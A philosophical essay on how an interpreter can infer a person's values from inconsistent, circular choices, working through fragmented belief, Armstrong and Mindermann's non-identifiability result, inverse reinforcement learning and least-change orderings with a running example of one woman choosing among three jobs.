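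The model also implies that she would never take the bank job if her friend offered her all three at once, because the school job is worth more to her whatever she believes about nights. We do not know which probability she would use, but she would take the hospital job if it were 0.1 and the school job if it were 0.9. If she did take the bank job, the interpreter would have her values wrong or would have missed some other belief.

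Her actual choices already pose a small difficulty, because a belief about night work at the hospital can't explain why she chose the bank over the school three times out of ten. We would have to attribute those choices to carelessness, or to something else about the jobs that she sometimes has in mind.

### Davidson's divided mind

Davidson also argued for a divided mind in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), but he wanted to explain how people can knowingly act against their own best judgement. In an example he borrowed from Freud, a man walking in a park throws a branch off the path into a hedge so that nobody will trip over it. On the tram home, he worries that it may be sticking out of the hedge, and he goes back to return it to the path. Suppose he thinks, all things considered, that the trip is not worth the trouble, and accepts the principle that one should act on such judgements.

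His desire to move the branch gives him a reason to go back, but he has already weighed this reason and found it too weak. The desire also makes him ignore his principle, though it is not a reason against the principle. Davidson thought that this was the source of the irrationality, and that it would be unremarkable if two people were involved. If a gardener grows a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into the garden, the gardener's wish causes the neighbour to want to come in, but it is not the neighbour's reason for coming.

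Davidson concluded that a single mind must have parts that affect one another in this way. The beliefs and desires in each part support one another, and each part is more consistent than the whole mind. The parts can overlap, and he denied that they need to be little agents.

Lewis needed only to suppose that he had failed to put some of his beliefs together, and the same may be true of Nora. Or she might expect no night work because she would like to work at the hospital. This would be wishful thinking, in which a desire causes a belief without giving any reason to think it true. Davidson's example is a young man who believes he has shapely calves because he wants to have them. Nora might then be harder to persuade, since she would still have the desire after hearing the evidence.

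Davidson admitted that dividing the mind goes against the principle of charity, since the point of the division is to allow someone's attitudes to conflict. He thought we can still make sense of the conflicts if they are small and the person's other attitudes are largely consistent.

### Too many fragments

If an interpreter can add another fragment for each choice that doesn't fit, no behaviour will count against the theory. With only three jobs, an interpreter who picks suitable values needs just one division, into two beliefs about night work, to fit all eight possible patterns of choice between the pairs, including Nora's circle in reverse. Her thirty choices alone are therefore no evidence that her beliefs are divided.

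Egan calls the search for constraints an urgent question and leaves it open. One proposal, which he credits to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, is that fragments should correspond to the way the mind actually stores information. Elga and Rayo don't require this, partly because they want to allow that creatures with very different minds can have the same information. They would divide situations finely enough to account for as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarsely enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. This would exclude a separate belief for each of Nora's thirty choices, but it gives no exact rule for how finely to divide situations. According to Elliott, Lewis wrote in a 1986 letter that our everyday understanding of people gives "no good guidance" on how a belief system splits into smaller states.

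Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, doubts that there are any fragments. What we remember depends heavily on cues. You may be unable to name the capital of Oregon until someone gives you its first three letters, "Sal". A cue can bring back one memory and not another even if the brain keeps both in the same memory system, so fragments are unlikely to match the divisions that psychologists have found. Norby thinks that if fragments are only a way of modelling people, they explain nothing, because a fragment then counts as active just when the person acts on the beliefs in it. Saying that Nora acts as if there were night work whenever her night-work fragment is active would tell us nothing about when she acts that way. If psychologists discovered when people use particular beliefs, they could state their findings without mentioning fragments.

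Norby adds that the theory makes belief too easy to have. Suppose someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, and his listener knows that the tooth isn't gold but goes along with the description to keep the conversation moving. The listener acts in one situation as if the tooth were gold, but plainly doesn't believe it.

Norby is right that giving Nora a second fragment doesn't by itself explain anything about her. But we can test the claim that she relies on different probabilities in different comparisons against more than the choices it was meant to explain. If thinking about the bank makes her expect night work at the hospital, she should say that she does when we ask her during that comparison, and she should be reluctant to sign up for an evening class if she takes the hospital job. If she gives the same answer about nights whichever job she is considering, we should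 drop the second belief. We can run these tests without deciding whether "fragment" refers to anything in her brain.

Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, defends fragmentation partly on the ground that nobody can search all of their long-term memory. Lai applies the idea to Anna, a historian who believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that at least one of them is false. Lai argues that Anna would have no grounds for this admission if all her beliefs formed one system, so her beliefs must be fragmented. This does not follow if beliefs come in degrees. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and Anna is 99 per cent sure of each. The probability that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so she should be about 95 per cent sure that the book contains a mistake. One assignment of probabilities covers everything she believes, so we don't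 need fragments to explain her beliefs. In contrast, no single probability of night work fits Nora's case, given the values we have assumed.

### What a divided person believes

If we treat a probability of 0.9 as belief and 0.1 as disbelief, Lewis's rule, like Stalnaker's, implies that Nora believes that the hospital job involves nights and also believes that it doesn't, though she doesn't believe the contradiction that it both does and doesn't. Lewis accepted that we could instead count her as believing only what is true according to every fragment, in which case she has no belief either way about nights.

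Elga and Rayo reject the rule that one row of the table is enough for belief. They would say that someone believes something if her table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with believing it. By that standard, Nora's case may have no straightforward answer. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, takes a similar view of people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often react as if they were not. He calls their state of belief "in-between".

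In *Direct or indirect realism*, Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2026) apply the idea of fragmented belief to conflicting everyday beliefs about vision. They suggest that these beliefs come from what people implicitly know about experiences of seeing and from an implicit model of how people direct their attention. They conclude that there is no single common-sense conception of vision, so philosophers cannot claim the authority of common sense for one of the conflicting beliefs.

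Averaging Nora's two probabilities does not settle the matter, because the result, 0.5, describes neither of the beliefs she acts on. At 0.5, the hospital would be worth 7, and she should choose the school over the hospital and the hospital over the bank, but she usually does the opposite in both comparisons.

Nora values the hospital at 10 without nights and at 4 with nights, whichever probability she is using, so an interpreter can tell what she values without deciding which belief is really hers. We need a probability only to say which of her actual offers is best by her own values, and for that we should find out about the job, since neither of her beliefs is a reliable guide to it.

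### False beliefs and contradictory ones

A belief can be false without conflicting with any of the person's other beliefs. Davidson describes coming home and walking into the house next door, which was a mirror image of his own. He was not surprised to find his neighbour's wife there, because she often visited, and he supposed that his own wife had been moving the furniture. He was wrong about where he was, but for a while he could explain everything he saw without giving up that belief, and correcting it did not require anyone to decide what he wanted.

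Suppose Nora had always put the probability of night work at the hospital at 0.9, when in fact the job involved none. She would have chosen the school over the bank and the bank over the hospital, and because these choices don't form a circle, nothing would have suggested a mistake. An interpreter who relied only on her choices would rank the hospital last, although it is the best of the three jobs by her own values and she would choose it first if she learned the truth.

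Contradictory beliefs are easier to notice because they can produce circular choices, but we cannot tell from the circle which belief is false. Both may be, as Lewis found with his beliefs about a street and a railway. If the hospital gives night work to half of its new staff by lot, Nora should put the probability of night work at 0.5, which neither of her beliefs does. Her offers then rank school, hospital, bank, which happens to be the order she wishes she preferred. Here too, we can correct her beliefs using facts about the hospital, without choosing among her values. An interpreter needs some independent knowledge of those facts, because inferring people's mistakes statistically from their choices alone is much harder.

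All of this assumes that only Nora's beliefs are divided. Egan mentions that standard decision theory also assumes unified desires, but sets that problem aside as "a different can of worms". Lai allows that desires may be fragmented too, and the parts into which Davidson divides the mind include desires. Suppose Nora has read her contract and knows for certain that the hospital job involves nights. When she compares it with the school, she thinks of the patients and values it at 9. When she compares it with the bank, she thinks of the sleep she would lose and values it at 5. With the school at 8 and the bank at 6, she makes the same circular choices, but she has no false belief to correct, and no single utility function represents what she wants.

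We can try to tell these cases apart by showing Nora the contract. If her beliefs about nights were the problem, the circle should disappear. But Egan's friend knew the power was off and still went upstairs to use the computer, so we would also have to ask Nora about nights as she chooses. If she has the bank's offer in front of her and tells us she knows about the nights, but she still chooses in a circle, then either her values are divided or she has some other belief about these jobs that we have not thought to ask about.

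## Why choices alone cannot separate values from mistakes

We can learn what Nora believes by asking her about nights while she chooses, but to infer her values from her beliefs and choices, we also need some idea of how she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such an idea, even an interpreter who knew what she would do in every possible situation could not work out what she values.

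We can describe an agent in three parts. Her policy is a complete list of what she would do in each situation. Her reward function, like a utility function, assigns a number to every action in every situation for how much she values it. Her planner turns her values into actions, and it includes her false beliefs, biases and lapses of attention. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the policy π if p(R) = π.

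An interpreter who sees only the policy cannot tell which planner and reward function produced it, just as someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 cannot tell whether they are 3 and 4, 12 and 1, or −3 and −4. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. As they admit, the proof is trivial, because one possible planner returns that policy whatever the reward function is.

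All six rankings of Nora's three jobs therefore fit her usual choices, even the three that count more than one of those choices as a mistake. If she really does value the school most, then the hospital, then the bank, as she wishes she did, her planner must make her choose wrongly between the hospital and the school and between the bank and the hospital. Observing more choices could not rule this out, because her policy already includes every choice she would make.

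Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour, already knew that behaviour can be ambiguous even when the agent is perfectly rational. Some ambiguities are harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes neither the best action nor the value ordering. Others matter more. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count the unknowns for an agent who maximises expected reward over time. By their formula, an agent who faces three situations with two actions in each has 22 unknowns, covering her rewards, discount rate and beliefs about what each action leads to, but her behaviour supplies only 3 numbers. An interpreter can reduce this ambiguity by watching a rational agent in enough different environments, but that does not help if nobody knows how rational she is.

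### Three decompositions of Nora's choices

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three decompositions that work for any agent. Here they are for Nora:

| Planner | Reward function | Why she takes the hospital over the school |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Taking the hospital when the alternative is the school is exactly what she wants |
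| Follows her policy whatever her values are | 0 for everything | She does it by rote and values neither job |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does in each situation, 0 for anything else | It is what she most wants to avoid, and she always does what she most wants to avoid |

The first row takes redescription to its limit by treating each job as a different option whenever the other available jobs change. Rawat and Rust describe a similar trick for agents whose choices vary. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, a standard model of noisy choice will reproduce the agent's behaviour perfectly. For Nora's choices between the hospital and the school, the rewards would be ln 0.9, or about −0.11, for the hospital and ln 0.1, or about −2.30, for the school. These rewards only restate how often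 she chooses each job, so they don't explain her choices.

We can also reverse a sensible decomposition. In the last section, we explained Nora's circular choices by supposing that she values the hospital at 10 without nights and 4 with them, the school at 8 and the bank at 6, and that her belief about nights depends on which option she compares the hospital with. We get the same choices if we negate all four values and suppose that she always picks the option she expects to be worst. When she compares the hospital with the school, the hospital's expected utility is −9.4 and the school's is −8, so she takes the hospital. When she compares the hospital with the bank, the hospital's expected utility is −4.6 and the bank's is −6, so she takes the bank. She also takes the school over the bank, which completes the circle.

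This would be a serious problem for anyone trying to act on Nora's behalf. Suppose a friend has to accept either the hospital job or the bank job for her, and knows only that one is worth 1 to her and the other 0. If he tosses a coin, his expected loss is 1/2 whichever job is better, and favouring one job would raise his worst-case expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the friend does, some reward function that fits her policy makes his loss at least half the largest possible loss.

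### Why simplicity does not help

These decompositions look contrived, and scientists usually avoid contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not help here. They measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the decomposition.

Suppose the simplest decomposition of Nora's policy has a program 10,000 bits long. Adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward function" gives her policy. A second short instruction turns the policy into any one of the three decompositions in the table. For example, "set every reward to 0 and follow this policy" gives the one with the empty reward function. If the two instructions together take 100 bits, none of the three needs a program longer than 10,100 bits. Reversing a decomposition adds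 only two minus signs, so a sensible account of Nora and its reverse are also almost equally simple.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible decomposition and every other decomposition takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the extra instructions are short. They have no independent test for whether a language is reasonable, but the assumption is modest, since ordinary programming languages have minus signs and easy ways to find the largest item in a list.

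A bigger difficulty is that a decomposition almost as simple as another need not be almost as likely. The usual way of turning program lengths into probabilities halves the probability for each extra bit, so a program ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. If the sensible decomposition were the simplest, even a small advantage in length could be enough to select it. The choice between a decomposition and its reverse would still be arbitrary, because the reverse might be shorter in a language that has a built-in command for finding the smallest item but none for finding the largest.

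Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible decomposition is not among the simplest. A sensible account of a person has to include the exact strength of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to values.

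These considerations show that a sensible decomposition is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest account of the person's behaviour, which may also be very complicated. If people's brains contain something like values and a planner, the sensible decomposition could be the shortest account. The three decompositions in the table would then be slightly longer, because each would have to include it to generate the policy. Whether brains work like this is an open question. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that they don't, and that people act by completing patterns they have learned from society. The paper appeals to Occam's razor to support this theory, in which people have no underlying utility function. A serious theory of human behaviour might therefore resemble the decomposition with the empty reward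 function.

Other measures of simplicity do not avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that much the same result holds if we also count how long the program takes to run. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function would favour the empty reward function, and limiting only the complexity of the planner would favour planners that just pick the action with the highest or lowest reward.

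### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

An interpreter can learn much more by assuming that the agent plans in one of a few ways. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, made this kind of assumption about agents who may have false beliefs and may discount the future in a way that makes them abandon their plans.

The agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. An agent multiplies a utility that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures how strongly she discounts. This hyperbolic discounting can reverse her preferences as an option gets closer. A naive agent does not foresee the reversal, while a sophisticated agent does. All the agents also make random errors. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(α × EU), where EU is its expected utility. If α is 0, the agent chooses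 at random, and as α rises, she picks the best action more reliably.

In one case, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, so if she had wanted doughnuts all along, she took a strange route. Each place has an immediate utility and a delayed one that arrives a step later. Suppose k is 1, the doughnuts are worth 10 at once and −6 afterwards, and the café is worth 6 at once and 6 afterwards. When the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, their values to her are

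doughnuts: 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3
café: 6/6 + 6/7 ≈ 1.9,

so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the café two steps away, they are

doughnuts: 10 − 6/2 = 7
café: 6/3 + 6/4 = 3.5,

and she gives in. Beth, a sophisticated agent with similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

To work backwards from such routes, Evans and colleagues gave every combination of utilities, beliefs, agent type, discount strength and noise a starting probability, then updated these probabilities with Bayes' rule based on what the agent did. From Alice's route, the algorithm inferred that she was either very error-prone or naive. If she was naive, she had to value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to make her walk past the doughnut shop. When they dropped the assumption that agents were well informed, the algorithm found another explanation for Beth's route,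 which was that she might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

In another case, an agent ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on one. The algorithm gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café. A version that did not model the discounting bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as an error.

Evans and colleagues then compared the algorithm with people. They showed 120 people a route like Alice's or Beth's, together with earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The participants rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In a second experiment, 71 people who had not seen the earlier trips wrote their own explanations, and for each route they and the algorithm agreed on the three most plausible kinds. This time, false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked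 above temptation. Finally, 50 people judged the agent who had eaten doughnuts twice, and 54 per cent (with a margin of error of 7 points) thought the agent preferred the café. Opinion may have been evenly divided, but people clearly did not just assume that the agent preferred what it chose most often.

The method works because its assumptions exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's decompositions. Since α is never negative, no agent in the model favors the actions that are worst by its own values. An agent can ignore its values only by choosing at random, so none can follow a fixed policy whatever its values. Evans and colleagues also treat an agent's undiscounted utilities as its preferences, which makes discounting a bias. Someone could accept all their calculations and still deny that Alice values the café more, because they think her desire at the door of the doughnut shop was as much hers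 as her earlier plan.

Choices can at least be evidence against a particular planner. If Nora had one utility function, unchanging beliefs and this kind of noise, the odds in her choices would multiply. She chose the hospital over the school by 9 to 1 and the school over the bank by 7 to 3, so the odds of choosing the hospital over the bank should be

9/1 × 7/3 = 21 to 1,

or about 95 per cent. She chose it only four times out of ten. An interpreter could add beliefs that change with the comparison, as we did in the last section, but would then be assuming a different planner.

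### When the model of the agent is wrong

Researchers often assume one unknown to infer another. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants only to win the game. With this assumption and some restrictions on what the players might believe, researchers can infer from where they serve how they think each serve affects their chances. Economists more often assume that people's beliefs are accurate and infer what they want. That assumption would mislead us about Nora, because at least one of her beliefs about nights is wrong. *More Than Irrational* (2025) instead models agents whose beliefs go wrong because they forget things, though it assumes that both the agent and the interpreter know how the environment works.

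Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any realistic model of human behaviour will contain errors, so we need to know whether a slightly wrong model leads us to infer slightly wrong values or very wrong ones. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models reduced those errors. They also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that a mistake about which options the agent had can be catastrophic.

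When a model of an agent is wrong, its results may not reveal the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward function remains well defined even when the agent does not decide as the model assumes, but it may not be the agent's own. In a simulation in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's true attitude to risk was not among the algorithm's candidates. With more observations, the algorithm became practically certain of a candidate that was close to the truth but wrong, so its confidence was no guide to whether it was right.

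Mistakes about an agent's beliefs also lead to mistakes about its values. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats them as a source of error in the estimated rewards, separate from having too few observations. If we were wrong about what Nora expects, observing another thousand of her choices would not necessarily correct our estimate of her values. Less is known about mistakes in modeling how an agent discounts the future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) leaves open what happens when the discount function an algorithm assumes differs from the agent's.

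Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied agents who are still finding out what they like, under two assumptions about how they learn. The first is that the agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero, though her mistakes can follow any pattern. They proved that an interpreter can then learn which action is best for her, but that no method is guaranteed to recover how she values the others. The second is that she makes the same random errors as Evans and colleagues' agents, and her estimates of her own rewards become accurate over time. In that case, the interpreter can recover her whole reward function, up to a constant.

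The difference arises because the second learner's errors show how much more she values one option than another. Suppose she eventually chooses the hospital 70 per cent of the time, the school 20 per cent and the bank 10 per cent, and her α is 1. The hospital is then worth ln(70/20), or about 1.25, more to her than the school, and the school is worth ln(20/10), or about 0.69, more than the bank. We can infer her values from her mistakes only because we have assumed how she makes them.

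### Inner states and the agent's kind

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern an agent's policy, so facts about what happens inside the agent might still help separate values from mistakes. In their example, a poker player has a hand that will lose only if her opponent holds two particular tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the tens. For this hand, one set of values is the exact negative of the other. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, or estimates them from his behaviour and calls when they are below one half.

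This is evidence in the ordinary sense, because it can separate explanations that predict the same choice. Similarly, if a brain scan showed that Nora remembers the recruiter's remark about night shifts only when someone mentions the bank, it would support the view that her beliefs are divided. But the poker player's procedure is easy to interpret only if we know which step represents her chance of winning, and brain states aren't marked with what they represent. The interpreter still needs a rule for deciding which states are desires and which belong to the planner. Lewis, for example, classified a state by what it typically does in creatures of the agent's kind.

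Facts about the agent's species are evidence too, but they do not give us values directly. Some researchers suggest that human biases were a good use of limited brainpower in the environments where our ancestors lived. If so, we could learn something about the human planner by studying those environments. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely hard in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they think is certainly false. We can also reverse the values we attribute to the whole species as easily as those we attribute to Nora, so we have to know what typical people want before we can learn from them that Nora is making a mistake.

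*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic because people's values support one another. If Miriam gets a flu shot, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. Such links could greatly reduce the number of choices an interpreter has to observe. But the inference assumes that Miriam acts to serve her ends. If she systematically acted against them, her flu shot would suggest that she wanted flu. The links therefore help us extend a decomposition once we assume she is roughly rational, but they can't justify that assumption.

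### Shared judgements and normative assumptions

In practice, people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Almost everyone would say that the last digits of a social security number should not affect what someone pays for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour.

Armstrong develops this idea in the essay *preferences as an instinctive stance*, arguing that to say an agent has certain preferences is to interpret the agent, not to state a fact about the world. We interpret one another in similar ways because evolution gave us similar equipment for empathy, so our interpretations feel like plain facts. Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting behaviour, whereas Armstrong's interpreter wants to know which preferences to satisfy. All the decompositions of Nora's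 policy predict the same behaviour, so this interpreter cannot choose between them by how well they predict.

Surveys and experiments can establish what people judge to be a bias, but treating those judgements as the standard for what Nora values is the interpreter's choice. Evans and colleagues made this choice when they tested their algorithm against human judges, and they listed finding an alternative standard as a priority for future work. People's judgements also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's puzzle and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

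The remaining option is to state the assumptions openly. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give several examples:

- Someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and this is not a good thing.
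- Moral values are more important than matters of taste.
- An idealised version of a person's preferences should leave out unconscious prejudices and fears.

A complete list of such assumptions would probably be too complex to write by hand. An algorithm that learns values can be compared to one that needs some labelled examples, because the labels provide information that behaviour does not. The assumption about shouting is partly a claim about what people usually feel, and we could look for evidence of it in their faces, bodies and reports. Ranking moral values above tastes is more clearly a choice, because two interpreters could agree about everything a person does and feels and still disagree about whether to adopt that ranking.

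Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what Nora wants is not obviously a question about what ought to be. On Lewis's view, common sense defines what a desire is, so someone who claimed that Nora always seeks what she least wants would be misusing the word "want". This is a good reason to reject the three decompositions in the table and the reversed ones. It helps much less in choosing between sensible decompositions, where common-sense judgments conflict.

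If we assume that Nora's enjoyment shows what she values and that she is bad at acting on it, her ordering is bank, school, hospital. If we assume instead that her wish shows what she values, her ordering is school, hospital, bank. Each assumption fits all thirty of her choices when paired with a suitable planner, so any reason to prefer one must come from something other than those choices.

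## The consistent ordering closest to the agent's choices

If an interpreter assumes that most of Nora's choices express what she values and the rest are mistakes, the natural candidate for her value ordering is the one that requires the fewest mistakes. Each of the six ways to rank the jobs contradicts some of her thirty choices. The ordering hospital, school, bank contradicts ten: her one choice of the school over the hospital, three of the bank over the school, and six of the bank over the hospital.

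| Ordering | Choices it contradicts | If she had chosen the bank over the hospital 8 times |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, school, bank | 10 | 12 |
| Bank, hospital, school | 12 | 10 |
| Hospital, bank, school | 14 | 16 |
| School, bank, hospital | 16 | 14 |
| School, hospital, bank | 18 | 20 |
| Bank, school, hospital | 20 | 18 |

The ordering closest to Nora's choices is hospital, school, bank. When someone's usual choices among three options form a circle, and she has made each comparison equally often, the closest ordering always reverses the choice with the smallest majority. For Nora, that is the bank over the hospital, which she chose six times out of ten. If she had chosen the bank over the hospital eight times, the smallest majority would have been for the school over the bank, and the closest ordering would have put the bank first. If she had done so seven times, the two orderings would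 have tied.

The result therefore rests on very little evidence. Suppose the probability that Nora chooses the school over the bank is 70 per cent, and the probability that she chooses the bank over the hospital is 60 per cent. If she made all thirty choices again, there would be about a 24 per cent chance that the ordering bank, hospital, school would fit them better than hospital, school, bank. The winning ordering also has the job she enjoyed least in first place.

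### Counting swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, extend this idea to choices from longer lists. Given an ordering P and a choice of a from a list A, they count the options on the list that P ranks above a. These are the options that would have to swap places with a to make the choice correct. Their swaps index is the lowest average number of swaps that any ordering achieves:

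I = min over P of Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a),

where f(A, a) is the share of all choices in which the agent faced A and took a. With lists of two, each choice needs either one swap or none, so Nora's index is 10/30, or 1/3.

A single choice from a longer list can require more than one swap. Suppose her friend now offers all three jobs at once and she takes the bank. That choice needs two swaps under hospital, school, bank and none under bank, hospital, school, so the two orderings tie at 12. Houtman and Maks's older measure counts only how many choices we would have to discard, so it still favours hospital, school, bank, which requires discarding 11 choices rather than 12. Apesteguia and Ballester prefer to count swaps because picking the worst option on a list is a more serious departure than picking the second best. But the number of swaps only roughly measures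 how much someone loses by a mistake, since neighbouring options may be almost equally good or differ greatly in value.

They also treat the index as a measure of how far to trust the ordering, and by that standard Nora's deserves little trust. Someone who went round the circle every time would also have an index of 1/3, with three orderings tied for closest. If Nora had tossed a fair coin for all thirty choices, the closest ordering would have contradicted about 11.5 of them on average, and ten or fewer about a quarter of the time. But the index leaves out some relevant evidence. Nora chose the hospital over the school nine times out of ten, a result that coin tosses would rarely produce.

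### A rule that never overrules a choice

Economists who don't want to call anyone's choices mistaken have a more cautious rule. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) ranks x above y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available. Nora has chosen each job over each of the others at least once, so the rule doesn't rank any two of them, even though she chose the hospital over the school nine times out of ten.

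The rule can never rank options in a circle if we know what the agent would take from every list. Suppose it did. She would have to take something from the list of all the options in the circle, and the option ranked above it would also be on that list. But the rule ranks one option above another only if she never takes the lower one when the higher one is available.

Suppose Nora had made each comparison only once, in her usual way. From those three choices alone, the rule would rank the jobs in a circle. If she then took the hospital from the list of all three, the rule would no longer rank the hospital and the bank against each other, because she would have chosen each when the other was available. It would still rank the hospital above the school and the school above the bank.

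Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule is the most informative one that never ranks anything on a list above an option the agent took from that list. An interpreter who wants to say more about Nora therefore has to treat some of her choices as mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel let an interpreter exclude certain choices before applying the rule, but they want the reasons stated openly. They don't claim to discover what people really value. In their view, choices should guide judgements of welfare simply because they are choices. The rule's failure to rank Nora's options is no objection to using it as a guide for policy, but it leaves us without a value ordering.

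The two methods can give opposite answers. To adapt one of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, suppose Nora makes a hundred choices:

- the hospital over the school, 48 times
- the school over the bank, 48 times
- the bank over the hospital, twice
- the school from the list of all three, twice

The closest ordering is hospital, school, bank, which needs only four swaps. But Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks the bank above the hospital, because she never took the hospital when she could have had the bank. Least change draws on 96 choices that bear only indirectly on the hospital and the bank. This is an advantage if her values are transitive, because ranking the hospital above the school and the school above the bank is evidence that she values the hospital above the bank. If we doubt that she has a transitive ordering, the direct comparisons are the only relevant evidence, and there are very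 few of them.

### When mistakes are rarer than true choices

The ordering closest to an agent's choices matches her values only if she chooses according to them more often than against them. Apesteguia and Ballester's exact condition is that if she values x above y, she chooses x more often than y across all the lists that contain both. They prove that if this holds and we have seen choices from every list, the closest ordering is the agent's own.

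The proof starts with any ordering other than the agent's own. Some two neighbouring options in it are in the wrong order. Exchanging them affects only the choices in which she took one of the two while the other was on the list. Since she takes the better one more often, the exchange removes more swaps than it adds. Repeating such exchanges eventually produces her own ordering, and the count falls at every step.

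Several common models of error meet the condition. In one, the agent estimates each option's value with some random noise. In another, she takes the best option more than half the time and otherwise picks at random from the rest.

Nora's record does not meet the condition under any ordering. All her choices were between two jobs, so the condition requires the better job to win each comparison, but the winners form a circle. The theorem could apply to her only if her real tendencies differ from her record, for instance if she usually prefers the hospital to the bank and chose the bank six times by chance. It therefore covers people whose circles are accidents of a small sample, but not people whose circles would persist however many times they chose, as some of Tversky's students' circles probably would have.

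A stable bias can also make the method fail without producing a circle. Suppose Nora values the school most, then the hospital, then the bank, but the school's letter is at the bottom of a pile, so she thinks of that job only two times in ten. She always takes the best of the jobs she is thinking about. In ten choices between each pair, she would typically take the hospital over the school eight times, the bank over the school eight times, and the hospital over the bank every time. The ordering hospital, bank, school contradicts only four of these choices, whereas her real ordering contradicts sixteen. The closest ordering therefore puts her favourite job last, even though its swaps index is about 0.13, much better than the 1/3 we found before.

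Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge that their index can fail when people overlook good options, and they offer a variant for such cases that does not treat all options alike. To use it well, an interpreter would need to know which options Nora tends to overlook. That is a fact about how she decides, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that her choices alone cannot establish it. They also said that an interpreter must bring normative assumptions to the evidence, and the claim that mistakes are rare is one of them.

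### Averaging over conflicting selves

We could treat each of the conflicting attitudes as the view of a different self and combine them, instead of treating some choices as mistakes. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, does this for people whose values change over time. In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She now values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her. But people often come to hold the values that suit their jobs, so if she joined the police she would probably value conformity more and find the work satisfying. Pettigrew proposes that she should choose using a weighted average of her different selves' utilities.

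We can apply the same arithmetic to selves that exist at the same time. In an earlier example, Nora valued the hospital at 9 when she thought of the patients and at 5 when she thought of the sleep she would lose, with the school at 8 and the bank at 6. If w is the weight we give to the self who thinks of the patients, the hospital's average utility is

9w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 4w.

With equal weights this is 7, so the ordering is school, hospital, bank. That is the order she wishes she preferred, but it contradicts 18 of her 30 choices, so averaging gives a very different result from least change. If w is above 3/4, the hospital comes first, and if w is below 1/4, it comes last. Someone therefore has to set the weights before averaging, and the second half of Pettigrew's book is about how to set them.

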